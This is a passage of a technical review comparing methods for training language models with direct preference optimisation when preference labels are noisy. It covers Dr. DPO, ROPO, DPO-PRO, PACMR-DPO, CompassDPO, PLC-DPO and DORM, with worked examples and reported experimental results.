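For β′ above 1, the odds formula multiplies every log-odds by β′/(β′ − 1). Dividing β by the same factor in plain DPO has exactly the same effect. With unlimited labels and a fully flexible model, Dr. DPO at β′ = 2 therefore produces the same model as DPO with half the β. Any advantage over DPO with a well-tuned β has to come from how real training differs from this ideal, such as limited data, shared parameters and early stopping.

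### When the vote comes out right

A majority vote gives the right answer whenever fewer than half of the labels for a comparison are wrong. The exact error rate doesn't matter, and it can vary between comparisons. Annotators might mislabel 5% of simple factual questions and 45% of long proofs, and the majority would still pick the better response for both. With rDPO, the developer would have to use one error rate for both.

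The condition applies to each comparison, though, not to the dataset as a whole. Suppose only 20% of a dataset's labels are wrong, but most of the errors are in comparisons where a long, mistaken answer looks more impressive than a short, correct one. Most labels for those comparisons may be wrong, in which case Dr. DPO will learn the wrong preference with full confidence. Label flips that depend on response length are the obvious way this could happen.

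The majority of recorded labels can be wrong even when each label has less than an even chance of being flipped. Suppose 55% of people prefer A, and a badly designed form records one in five of their votes as votes for B but records all votes for B correctly. Only 44% of the recorded labels favour A, so A loses the vote.

Even a correct majority vote discards information, because it treats a 51% preference and a 95% preference as equally certain. This is harmless if the 49% who disagreed made mistakes, but not if they had different tastes.

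### One label per comparison

Most preference datasets contain a single label for each pair, so a flipped label cannot be corrected by a majority vote on that pair. As with rDPO, only similar, correctly labelled pairs can counteract it.

Dr. DPO's reweighting develops gradually during training. At the start, every margin is 0 and every weight is 1, so the first Dr. DPO step is identical to a DPO step. The model then learns whatever pattern most labels support, and the labels that contradict it begin to lose weight. A pair with a margin of −6 has a coefficient close to 1 under DPO and about 0.002 under Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, before normalisation. If the early pattern was a bad one, such as favouring long answers, Dr. DPO also reduces the weight of the labels that could have corrected it. The rDPO correction does not depend on the model's ranking in this way.

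The weights also depend on batch size, because the average in the denominator covers only the pairs in the current batch in the pseudocode that Wu and colleagues published. With a batch of one, the weight is always 1 and Dr. DPO is plain DPO. With a batch of two at β′ = 1, the flipped pair gets a weight of 0.22 if its partner is the easy pair, but a weight of 1 if its partner is the hard pair, which has the same loss. In larger batches, the weights depend less on which pairs happen to be grouped together. The odds formula assumes an average over the whole dataset, so results with small batches should fall between its predictions and plain DPO.

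### The original experiments

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF, with one pass of fine-tuning followed by one pass of preference training at β = 0.1. In the noisy versions, they randomly flipped 10% to 40% of the labels. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model favoured the chosen response. Win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen one.

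| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips (%) | Accuracy, 40% flipped (%) | Win rate, no added flips (%) | Win rate, 40% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO did best in every column, and it also had the highest accuracy at the noise levels in between. But when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, its win rate rose by five points while its accuracy fell by seven. Random flips add no information about which responses are better, so the win rate must partly reflect something else, or chance. The results have no error bars. Random flipping is also the easiest case for a majority vote, because no group of comparisons ends up with mostly wrong labels.

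Dr. DPO's lead varied in other tests. With Llama-2-13B, it won 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 59.1% for DPO and 60.5% for rDPO. When the researchers masked or replaced 5 to 15% of the tokens in the HH-RLHF text, its accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 points higher than DPO's. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, Dr. DPO had a win rate of 71% and DPO had 47% at a sampling temperature of 0.5. The paper doesn't mention any added flips for this test.

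Wu and colleagues interpret gains on unflipped data as a sign that the original labels were already noisy. The odds formula suggests that the gains could also come from Dr. DPO letting the model move further from its reference, which it does whether or not any labels are wrong. They ran the TL;DR test with β = 0.5, which keeps the model quite close to its reference. On HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped, however, the model's divergence from the reference was lower under Dr. DPO (7.96) than under DPO (8.32).

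The best β′ fell as the noise increased, so the method still requires some knowledge of ε. A default of 1 performed reasonably throughout, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks may require a search for a better value.

### ROPO: reweighting, then filtering

Liang and colleagues arrived at a very similar weight in ROPO, short for Robust Preference Optimization. Their update coefficient is

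[4α/(1 + α)²] × σ(−s) × [1 + α σ(s)],

where α is at least 1 and the first bracket scales the peak to 1. Multiplying out the rest gives σ(−s) + α σ(s)σ(−s), which is the DPO coefficient plus α times the Dr. DPO coefficient at β′ = 1 before normalisation. The corresponding loss is a mixture of the DPO loss and a second term, σ(−s).

Liang and colleagues prove that the second term alone leads to a majority vote under uniform noise below one half. They keep some of the DPO loss to soften the learned preferences, partly in the hope of avoiding discrimination against minorities. With α = 14, the value in their main experiments, a flexible model would turn a 51% share of labels into a 58% preference and a 74% share into 97%, while a pure majority vote would give 100% in both cases.

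The four pairs have coefficients of 0.17, 1.00, 0.59 and 0.59, so the near tie again gets the most weight. For pairs with extremely negative margins, the coefficient levels off near 0.25, so every label has some effect on ROPO's training step.

ROPO's filtering step treats the choice of weights as an optimisation problem, in which each weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to the number of pairs the developer wants to keep. The solution gives a weight of 1 to the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 to the rest. In practice, the developer trains the model for a while, ranks all the pairs by loss, drops the 20% with the highest losses, and repeats. The total loss never rises from one round to the next, so the procedure converges, but this does not guarantee that the dropped labels were wrong.

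ROPO replaces the dropped pairs so that their prompts aren't lost along with their labels. For each dropped pair, the current model generates several new responses. ROPO pairs each new response with each of the two originals, always labeling the original as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. This gives the model new comparisons, but it assumes that the dataset's answers are better than the model's own, which becomes less likely to hold as the model improves.

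Liang and colleagues present their ROPO loss as better than DPO's at telling flipped pairs from clean ones. When they trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR with added flips, flipped pairs made up 60% of the fifth of the data with the highest losses under ROPO, but only about 34% under DPO. The difference comes from the model that each loss produces, since both losses fall steadily as the margin rises and would rank one model's pairs in the same order. DPO fits more of the flipped labels as training continues, so fewer of those pairs have high losses. Even with ROPO, 40% of the pairs in that top fifth had labels that the researchers had not flipped.

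ROPO beat DPO, cDPO, rDPO and another preference loss, IPO, on three datasets and two 7-billion-parameter models, as judged by GPT-4. The comparison did not include Dr. DPO. For Mistral-7B on TL;DR, flipping 40% of the preference labels cut DPO's win rate from 63.0% to 49.6%, but ROPO's only from 79.0% to 75.8%. One ablation, with Mistral-7B on the UltraFeedback dataset, separates the effects of ROPO's components.

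| Method | No added flips (%) | 20% flipped (%) | 40% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new pairs | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

At 40% noise, the reweighted loss added 3.7 points and filtering added another 1.7, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component. With no added flips, the reweighted loss lowered performance by 1.4 points, as expected of a rule that reduces the influence of hard pairs, and the new pairs offset the drop. Because these pairs are extra training data, ROPO's lead on unflipped datasets doesn't show that reweighting helps there.

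### Best cases and worst cases

In most of the literature, "distributionally robust" describes a cautious method, as the name suggests. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define the field as the search for decisions that perform best under the worst distribution in some plausible set. In training, this means considering somewhat different proportions of the data, choosing those that make the loss highest, and training the model to do well on them.

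Dr. DPO does the reverse. Its starting objective uses the nearby distribution that maximises the log-likelihood of the labels, and so minimises the loss. In the paper's worked example, a clean pair has a loss of 0.1 and a flipped pair has a loss of 1.0. With β′ = 0.1, their weights are about 2 and 0 respectively, and the total loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' description of the method as optimising for the worst case.

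The difference comes down to a sign. Suppose a penalty with constant 1 limits how far the weights can stray from equality.

- The optimistic choice, which minimises the loss, gives each pair a weight proportional to σ(s). This is Dr. DPO with β′ = 1.
- The pessimistic choice, which maximises the loss, gives each pair a weight proportional to 1/σ(s). Multiplied by the DPO coefficient, this comes to e^(−s), or 0.05, 1, 7.4 and 7.4 for the four pairs before normalisation.

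The flipped pair has about 150 times the influence of the easy pair under the pessimistic rule, compared with 18 times under DPO and 2 times under Dr. DPO. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) draws the same contrast for noisy labels in general.

*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* makes the optimistic choice because samples with a large loss are more likely to have wrong labels.

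The sign also affects a theorem by Wu and colleagues, which states that the Dr. DPO loss, plus a term that shrinks with more data, is an upper bound on the loss under an ideal distribution in which every ranking is correct. The proof drops a minus sign and bounds the log-likelihood instead of the loss. With the sign restored, the Dr. DPO loss is a lower bound, up to a constant, because it is the best case among nearby distributions. A low Dr. DPO loss therefore does not guarantee a low loss on correct labels.

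Pessimistic methods are instead meant for cases where the training data differ from what the model meets in use. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, want a model that still works when its users' preferences differ from those of the people who labelled the data. Their KLDPO guards against the worst reweighting of the dataset within a fixed divergence, and their WDPO uses a different measure of distance between distributions. For log-linear policies, they prove that the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply the same worst-case approach to changes in the prompts. *TPO* (2026) classes KLDPO and WDPO as methods for shifts in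 the data, and rDPO and Dr. DPO as methods for noise.

The two camps disagree about what a high loss means. Suppose a tenth of the annotators prefer blunt answers and the rest prefer gentle ones. The model learns to be gentle, so the blunt annotators' pairs have high losses. A pessimistic method gives those pairs more weight, which helps if many future users like bluntness. Dr. DPO gives them less weight, which helps if those annotators misread the instructions. The losses are the same in both cases, so a developer has to choose between the methods on other grounds.

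A developer can be pessimistic without trusting high-loss pairs, however. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who can choose up to K labels to flip. In a log-linear model, flipping a label changes the pair's gradient by an amount that depends only on how much the two responses' features differ, so the developer can compute it before training. The paper's Trim-K method drops the K pairs where a flip would change the gradient most, whatever their labels or losses. If no attack took place, this discards informative pairs.

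### DPO-PRO: caution about the preference alone

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a worst case over the entire dataset can put weight on prompts and responses that rarely occur. They argue that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, and that the lasting uncertainty is about which response people prefer. Their method, DPO-PRO, applies the worst case only to that preference.

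It starts from a soft label q, the estimated probability that response A is better. Several annotators' votes can supply this estimate, as can repeated queries to an AI judge. The method then considers every probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q),

where the developer sets ρ, and trains on the one that gives the highest loss. If the model favours B, the worst case is q + √(ρ q(1 − q)). If the model favours A, it is q − √(ρ q(1 − q)). Both are cut off at 0 and 1. No inner search is needed, which keeps the extra cost negligible.

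Kim and colleagues show that DPO-PRO is equivalent to adding a penalty on the size of the margin, and that this penalty is largest when q is near one half. With ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.74, a flexible model would settle on a 60% preference for A, compared with 74% under DPO and 100% under Dr. DPO at β′ = 1. In a close case such as q = 0.55, the worst case always opposes the model's current preference, so the model stays at exactly 50%, whereas a majority vote would pick A.

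A large practical limitation is that DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO with ordinary binary labels, because q is then 0 or 1 and the permitted range shrinks to a single point. A developer can smooth the labels first, but the allowed deviation is then the same for every pair.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on UltraFeedback with a small model, Phi-3-mini. They added noise by mixing each soft label with its reverse, at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. They used a reward model and GPT-4o-mini separately to measure how often the trained model's response beat the dataset's chosen one. The DPO-PRO figures here are for ρ = 0.1.

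| Method | Reward model, noise 0.3 (%) | Reward model, noise 0.6 (%) | GPT-4o-mini, noise 0.3 (%) | GPT-4o-mini, noise 0.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.2 | 21.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.1 | 21.4 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO | 27.0 | 24.1 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO led on the reward-model measures at every noise level, but at 0.3 Dr. DPO was ahead for all three values of ρ they tried. The pattern fits the majority-vote calculation. At 0.3 most labels are still correct, and Dr. DPO gains by exaggerating the majority preference. At 0.6 most are wrong, so Dr. DPO exaggerates the error, while DPO-PRO limits how much the model learns from it. The differences are small and have no error bars, and the batches contained only two pairs, which leaves Dr. DPO little room to reweight.

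A second experiment had Llama 3 8B write reward functions for a maternal health programme that must decide which mothers to call. With no added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. At a noise level of 0.3, the order reversed, and DPO won 45.0%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. Robustness to noise cannot explain why DPO-PRO's win rate nearly doubled when its training labels got worse.

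## The view that each pair needs its own correction

Flipped pairs and near ties are both bad data, but they need different remedies. Reversing the label of a flipped pair would let a model learn the correct preference from it, while reversing the label of a near tie would only replace one arbitrary choice with another.

The corrections for the four invented pairs differ widely, as their ideal update coefficients show. A negative coefficient means training pushes the model towards the response labelled as rejected.

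| Pair | Margin s | DPO coefficient | Ideal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy correct pair | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Near tie | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hard correct pair | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Flipped pair | −2 | 0.88 | −0.12 |

If the flipped pair were labelled correctly, it would have a margin of 2 and a coefficient of σ(−2) = 0.12, so its ideal coefficient under the wrong label is −0.12. The global rules do not come close to the ideal values in the last column. At ε = 0.2, cDPO still gives the flipped pair a coefficient of 0.68, and Dr. DPO gives the near tie a larger coefficient than any other pair. Critics of global rules want a method that reinforces, reverses or neutralises each label depending on the pair.

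### What a weight can change

The most formal version of the argument comes from Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. Take a single comparison between responses A and B, and let q be the share of recorded labels that favour A. Let u be the model's margin in favour of A, g⁺ the weight that the pair receives when its label favours A, and g⁻ the weight when its label favours B. The average weighted loss is

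−q g⁺ log σ(u) − (1 − q) g⁻ log σ(−u).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q g⁺ σ(−u) = (1 − q) g⁻ σ(u). Since σ(u)/σ(−u) = e^u, the best margin is

u = log[q/(1 − q)] + log(g⁺/g⁻).

The term log[q/(1 − q)] is the margin that plain DPO would learn from the recorded labels. Weighting can change the learned margin only through the ratio g⁺/g⁻. If a rule gives the pair the same weight whichever way its label points, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and a flexible model learns the same margin as it would under plain DPO. For example, halving the weight of every pair on a contentious topic slows learning on that topic but does not correct any wrong preference.

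Dr. DPO moves the optimum because its weight depends on the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. But the size of the resulting exaggeration depends on β′, not on how many labels are wrong.

If η is the true share of people who prefer A, the model recovers it when

log(g⁺/g⁻) = log[η/(1 − η)] − log[q/(1 − q)].

The required ratio varies widely between comparisons, even when chance flips one label in five throughout the dataset.

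| True preference for A | Share of labels favouring A | Required ratio g⁺/g⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 56% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 74% | 3.2 |
| 99% | 79% | 26 |

A perfectly even comparison needs no reweighting, but in a clear-cut one each label for the better response has to outweigh 26 labels for the worse one, so no single ratio suits both. This is a good argument for individual weights, but other kinds of global correction can still work. Under the same uniform noise, rDPO corrects all four rows with one constant because it subtracts a reversed loss instead of multiplying by a positive weight. The argument for individual treatment is stronger when some comparisons have more flipped labels than others, since one value of ε cannot fit them all.

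Qu and colleagues also prove that a two-level training problem would find the right ratios. The inner level trains the model on the weighted noisy labels, and the outer level chooses the weights that make the resulting model do best on clean preferences. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can set the margin for each comparison without affecting any other. It also assumes that a comparison's chance of entering the training set or the clean set does not depend on which response is better, and that every comparison has some chance of entering both.

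This is a strong assumption. A developer with clean labels for every comparison could train on them directly and ignore the noisy ones. Nobody knows η or q for a real comparison, so Qu and colleagues present the theorem as describing what reweighting could recover in ideal conditions rather than as a practical method.

The theorem also depends on the assumption of a fully flexible model. In a real network, comparisons share parameters, so a weight that ignores the label's direction can change the outcome: lowering the weight of one group of pairs lets the model fit the others better. Such weights may therefore still help in practice, but any benefit must come from this trade-off between comparisons or from stopping early, not from correcting the labels.

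### PACMR-DPO: weights learned from consistency

Qu and colleagues propose a practical method called PACMR-DPO, short for prompt-augmentation-consistency meta-reweighted DPO. For each pair, a small neural network takes the margin s and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards, where a response's implicit reward is β log(π_θ/π_ref). The network outputs two values, a and b, and the pair's weight is σ(as + b), which lies between 0 and 1.

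Reversing a label changes the sign of s, so the weight can depend on the label's direction, as the theorem requires. The reward sum lets the network distinguish pairs with equal margins. Suppose training has made both responses in the hard correct pair more likely and both responses in the flipped pair less likely. The two pairs still have s = −2, but their sums differ, so they can receive different weights. It is less clear why the sum should indicate which label is wrong, and Qu and colleagues suggest only that it may carry a signal about noise.

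The developer lacks clean labels to train the network on, so PACMR-DPO uses consistency as the training signal instead. It relies on the principle that rephrasing a prompt should not change which response is better.

1. The network weights a batch of labelled pairs, and the model takes a trial step on them.
2. The method draws a further batch from the same noisy dataset and ignores its labels. Each prompt comes with a rephrased version, produced by translating it from English into Chinese and back. The responses stay as they are, because rewriting them could change which is better.
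3. The trial model ranks the two responses under the original prompt. If it gives one of them a probability of at least 60%, that ranking becomes the target. Otherwise the method drops the pair from this check.
4. A consistency loss measures how badly the trial model's ranking under the rephrased prompt fits the target.
5. The network raises the weights of labelled pairs whose gradients would also reduce the consistency loss and lowers the others. The model then takes its real step with the new weights.

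Step 5 would normally require differentiating through the trial step, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. Qu and colleagues instead shift the model's parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the gradient of the consistency loss and measure how much each labelled pair's loss changes. They also train only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and freeze the rest of the model.

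A model can be consistent and still wrong, however. One that always prefers the longer answer passes the test, because translating the prompt back and forth does not change the length of the responses. If the consistency loss can fall without the model's preferences improving, the weights learned from it may preserve a bias.

Qu and colleagues flipped labels at random in TL;DR and HH-RLHF, then compared the average weights of flipped and unflipped pairs. The last column shows the share of the total weight that still goes to flipped labels, calculated by multiplying each average by its number of pairs.

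| Dataset | Labels flipped | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Flipped pairs' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| TL;DR | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

The weights roughly halve the flipped pairs' share on TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, but barely change it on HH-RLHF with 40% flipped. The original labels in both datasets also contain errors, which narrows the gap between the averages but cannot explain why the gap shrinks as the researchers flip more labels. The network's inputs come from a model trained on those labels, so they become less informative as label noise increases and the developer needs them more.

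The learned weights had a higher win rate than a fixed weight of σ(s) in five of six settings, by 2.5 to nearly 12 points. The fixed weight is Dr. DPO's weight at β′ = 1 without the normalisation.

### CompassDPO: mixing in the reversed label

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CompassDPO* that cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO modify the objective as a whole without controlling how much individual pairs in a batch shape each update. The first version, from March 2026, called the method wDPO (unrelated to WDPO, the pessimistic method of Xu and colleagues). It reported that fewer than 30% of the samples supplied more than half of the gradient energy, a measure of how large each sample's gradient is.

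The revised version tracks the share of energy from the top 30% of samples in each batch and an index economists use to measure market concentration. Under DPO, both rise during training, while accuracy on held-out preferences stalls or declines. Liu and colleagues call this gradient dominance and treat it as a failure of DPO when labels are unreliable.

But a concentrated gradient does not by itself show that the labels dominating it are wrong. DPO's coefficient shrinks as the model learns a pair, so the remaining gradient necessarily comes more and more from pairs the model has not learned. If the four invented pairs differed only in their coefficients, the hard correct pair and the flipped pair would together supply 86% of the squared gradient, half of it useful and half harmful. The comparison of the two methods is also uneven, because Liu and colleagues ran DPO for three passes over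 the data to bring out the trend, but CompassDPO for only one.

CompassDPO has two parts. The part that controls direction mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label:

(1 − w) ℓ(s) + w ℓ(−s).

This is the cDPO loss with the constant ε replaced by a mixing weight w for each pair, so the update coefficient is σ(−s) − w. Most pairs have w = 0 and keep the ordinary DPO loss. To choose which pairs get a nonzero w, the method calculates how much each pair's loss would fall if its label were reversed. That reduction is ℓ(s) − ℓ(−s), which simplifies to −s, so it is largest for the pairs with the most negative margins.

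A function called sparsemax then divides a fixed budget, set by the developer, among the pairs with positive gains. It gives zero to any pair whose gain is at least 1 below the largest in the batch. The average of w over the batch cannot exceed the budget. If the batch contains only the four invented pairs and the budget is 0.1, the total to distribute is 0.4, and the hard correct pair and the flipped pair each get w = 0.2. Their coefficients fall from 0.88 to 0.68, while those of the easy pair and the near tie do not change. CompassDPO does no mixing during the first 30% of training because margins are unstable then.

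The part that controls magnitude puts a soft cap on high losses. It sets a threshold τ at a fixed quantile of the losses in the batch, after mixing. If a loss ℓ is above τ, the method replaces it with

(1 − λ) ℓ + λτ,

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is greater for losses further above the threshold. With λ and τ treated as constants, this multiplies the pair's gradient by 1 − λ, so λ = 0.5 halves its pull. The overall amount of capping also has a budget, which rises when a batch contains many negative or weak margins. A pair above the threshold loses some influence but stays in the training data, which preserves some of the value of hard pairs.

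The revision kept this mechanism but changed the explanation for it. The March version distinguished hard noise, meaning clearly wrong labels, from ambiguous comparisons, and argued that a single global rule could not suit both. *CompassDPO* instead describes the two parts as controls on the direction and size of each update, and says that many high-loss pairs may be hard examples that are useful for training. This explanation fits the mechanism better. A near tie at s = 0 has a loss of only 0.69, and reversing its label would not lower that loss, so mixing leaves it unchanged. The cap would affect it only in a batch where most losses were even lower. Both parts therefore respond to labels that contradict the model rather than to ambiguity itself.

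### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), short for Posterior Label Correction DPO, gives near ties their own category. It treats every pair as being in one of three hidden states. The model should learn the label if the pair is clean, learn the reverse if it is flipped, and not strongly favour either response if it is tied. The method spreads each pair's weight over all three states instead of assigning it fully to one.

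The evidence is again the margin, this time measured against other pairs. PLC-DPO keeps running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the margins, and converts each margin into z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the mean. It then gives each state a score:

- clean: log π_clean + z/τ_dir
- flipped: log π_flip − z/τ_dir
- tied: log π_tie − |z|/τ_tie

The three π values are prior weights for the states, and the two τ values, called temperatures, set how quickly the scores change with z. All five are the same for every pair. The state weights are the exponentiated scores, rescaled to sum to 1. Cho and colleagues caution that these weights only steer the training signal and are not calibrated probabilities that a label is wrong.

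PLC-DPO gives each state its own loss and averages the three using the state weights. The clean loss is ℓ(s), the ordinary DPO loss, and the flipped loss is ℓ(−s). The tied loss is log(1 + e^|s|), which equals the larger of the other two. It is lowest at s = 0, so it pulls the model towards indifference between the two responses.

Two safeguards limit the correction. The method uses plain DPO for the first part of training (7% by default), then increases the correction to a maximum strength. For each pair, it blends the corrected loss with the DPO loss according to how clearly one of the three states dominates. If the states have equal weight, it uses only the DPO loss.

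Cho and colleagues tested the method's components by removing them one at a time, using a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The full method won an average of 59.0% of comparisons with DPO. This fell to 51.6% without the flipped state, and to 53.4% in a version that only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs, without reversing or neutralising any. These results support the critics' claim that correcting a label can achieve more than reducing its weight. Removing the tied state lowered the average only to 57.6%. The averages cover four benchmarks that Cho and colleagues selected because the components' effects were clearest there.

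They tested near ties more directly by replacing some UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two responses had exactly equal scores. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 points with no added ties to 18.5 points when added ties made up 30% of the data. PLC-DPO also stayed ahead of RE-PO, which weighs the recorded label against the reversed one but has no tied state.

Cho and colleagues took a model trained on the original data and used it to weight the exact ties without further training. The state weights suggest that the tied state contributed little to recognising these pairs.

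| State | Mean weight, exact ties | Mean weight, other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Flipped | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Tied | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The method treated the exact ties mostly as clean pairs, and weighted them more as flipped pairs than as ties. This can happen when a model strongly favours one of two equally good responses, perhaps for its style or length, because the margin then resembles that of a clean or flipped pair.

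### DORM: weights for reward-model data

DORM addresses the same problem in reward model training. Zhang and colleagues want to give more weight to examples where the model's predictions are uncertain, since it can learn most from those, and less to examples whose labels contradict its confident predictions, since those labels may be wrong.

To measure uncertainty, they run the reward model several times on the same example, switching off a different random set of its neurons each time. The variance of the predictions is the uncertainty. The disagreement is the distance between the label and the average prediction, divided by the range of the predictions. A label one point from the average therefore counts as a disagreement of 1 if the predictions span a full point, but 10 if they span only a tenth of a point. The starting weight is

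exp(uncertainty − γ × disagreement),

where γ is a constant that the developer sets.

This could separate the hard correct pair from the flipped one, but only if the model is more uncertain about the hard pair. If it has confidently learned to favour long proofs, both pairs will have low uncertainty and high disagreement, and DORM's starting weights will reduce the influence of both.

DORM then adjusts the weights to reduce the model's loss on a separate validation set, with a penalty for moving far from the starting weights. Unlike PACMR-DPO, CompassDPO and PLC-DPO, it uses labels from outside the training data. Those labels seem to matter more than the starting weights. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, ordinary training scored 85.3, the starting weights alone 86.4, the validation step alone 89.1, and both together 90.2. To make the comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues added the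 validation examples to the training data of the versions without the validation step.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues save computation by having DORM assign one weight to each of five source datasets rather than to each example. A hard correct pair and a flipped pair from the same source therefore get the same weight, whichever way their labels point. By the logic of the weight-ratio theorem, such weights would not change what a fully flexible model learns about any comparison that occurs in only one source. DORM's gains must come from changing how much a limited model fits each source.

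During training, the weight of HelpSteer2, a set of human annotations, rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while that of OffsetBias fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues take the fall as a sign that OffsetBias is noisy or less reliable. But its creators designed it to counter common biases in models that judge responses, so it may contain many correct labels that are hard for a biased model to predict. If the validation set has few such cases, reducing the weight of OffsetBias would lower the validation loss even if all its labels were correct.

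*PORT* instead weights individual token positions within a pair, based on how the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected tokens rank within the batch. However, the two constants that turn ranks into weights are the same throughout.

### How individual the corrections are

Methods presented as treating pairs individually still depend on constants shared by the whole dataset. CompassDPO's mixing budget plays much the same role as ε in cDPO. Averaged over a batch, mixing lowers the update coefficients by at most the budget, while cDPO lowers them by ε. CompassDPO concentrates the reduction on a few pairs, but a developer who does not know how many labels are wrong has no obvious way to set the budget. A pair's correction also depends on the other pairs in its batch. A pair with a margin of −2 may receive part of the budget in one batch but none in another that contains a pair with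 a margin of −4.

PLC-DPO relies even more on shared constants. When a pair's margin equals the running mean, z is 0 and the state weights are exactly the priors, whatever the pair contains. If the three priors are equal, the tied state can never outweigh both of the others, because its score falls as z moves away from 0 in either direction while one of the other scores rises. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, changing τ_dir alone moved the average win rate over DPO between 52.9% and 60.1%. PLC-DPO beat DPO at every setting Cho and colleagues tried, so the choice mainly affects the size of the gain.

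CompassDPO and PLC-DPO also can never treat the hard correct pair and the flipped pair differently, because both base their corrections on how a pair's margin compares with those of other pairs, and these two pairs have the same margin. The next table shows the results of each method on a batch of only the four invented pairs. The CompassDPO column uses a budget of 0.1 and leaves out the soft cap. The PLC-DPO column uses equal priors, temperatures of 1 and the full correction strength, with the blend proportional to confidence. These settings are for illustration and are not recommended values.

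| Pair | Ideal | CompassDPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy correct pair | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Near tie | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Hard correct pair | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Flipped pair | −0.12 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

PLC-DPO halves the flipped pair's pull and reduces the hard pair's pull by the same amount. The near tie keeps almost all of its pull, because no state dominates and the method falls back on the DPO loss. Cho and colleagues describe this fallback as safe. It is safer than a confident mistake, but plain DPO still trains the model to prefer one of the two nearly tied responses. A higher prior for the tied state would reduce the near tie's pull, but it would also reduce the pull of every other pair whose margin is close to average.

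PACMR-DPO can separate the last two rows through the reward sum, but its two inputs and its target rankings all come from the model being trained. This dependence is a problem early in training. *PORT* finds that, under uniform flips, downweighting suspect pairs reduces gradient bias only when the noise rate exceeds the average of σ(−s) over correctly labelled pairs. That average is 0.5 at the start of training, so the condition fails for any noise rate below one half, and reweighting removes more good signal than bad.

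Delaying the correction gives the model time to learn which labels are likely to be wrong, but it trains on the same flawed data in the meantime. If it develops a bias towards long answers early on, the method can treat the labels that would correct that bias as errors, as can happen with Dr. DPO. Reversing labels can then do more harm than reducing their weights. Dr. DPO still trains the model slightly in the right direction on the hard but correctly labelled pair, while a method confident enough to reverse that pair's label would train the model to prefer the faulty proof.

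Cho and colleagues checked for this kind of self-confirmation. After they flipped 20% of the labels, PLC-DPO gave the flipped pairs an average flipped-state weight of 0.473, compared with 0.197 for the rest. It gave a random flipped pair a higher weight than a random unaltered pair 73% of the time, and extending the initial DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training barely changed that figure. But unaltered pairs were four times as numerous, so they received about 62% of the total flipped-state weight. Some unaltered pairs must have had wrong labels from the start, though probably not most. Artificial flips also cannot reveal an error that the model shares with its reference, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

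## Are wrong labels spread evenly across the dataset?

Researchers who test a method on artificial noise usually flip labels at random, and both cDPO and rDPO assume that real errors occur the same way. But noise can also be structured, meaning that the chance of an error depends on features of the pair, such as response length, topic or annotator. If the noise is even, one constant can correct it. If it is uneven but most labels for every kind of pair are right, using one constant gives wrong estimates of how strong the preferences are. If most labels for some kind of pair are wrong, a model trained with the global rules described so far can learn that preference backwards.

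### One constant for two kinds of pairs

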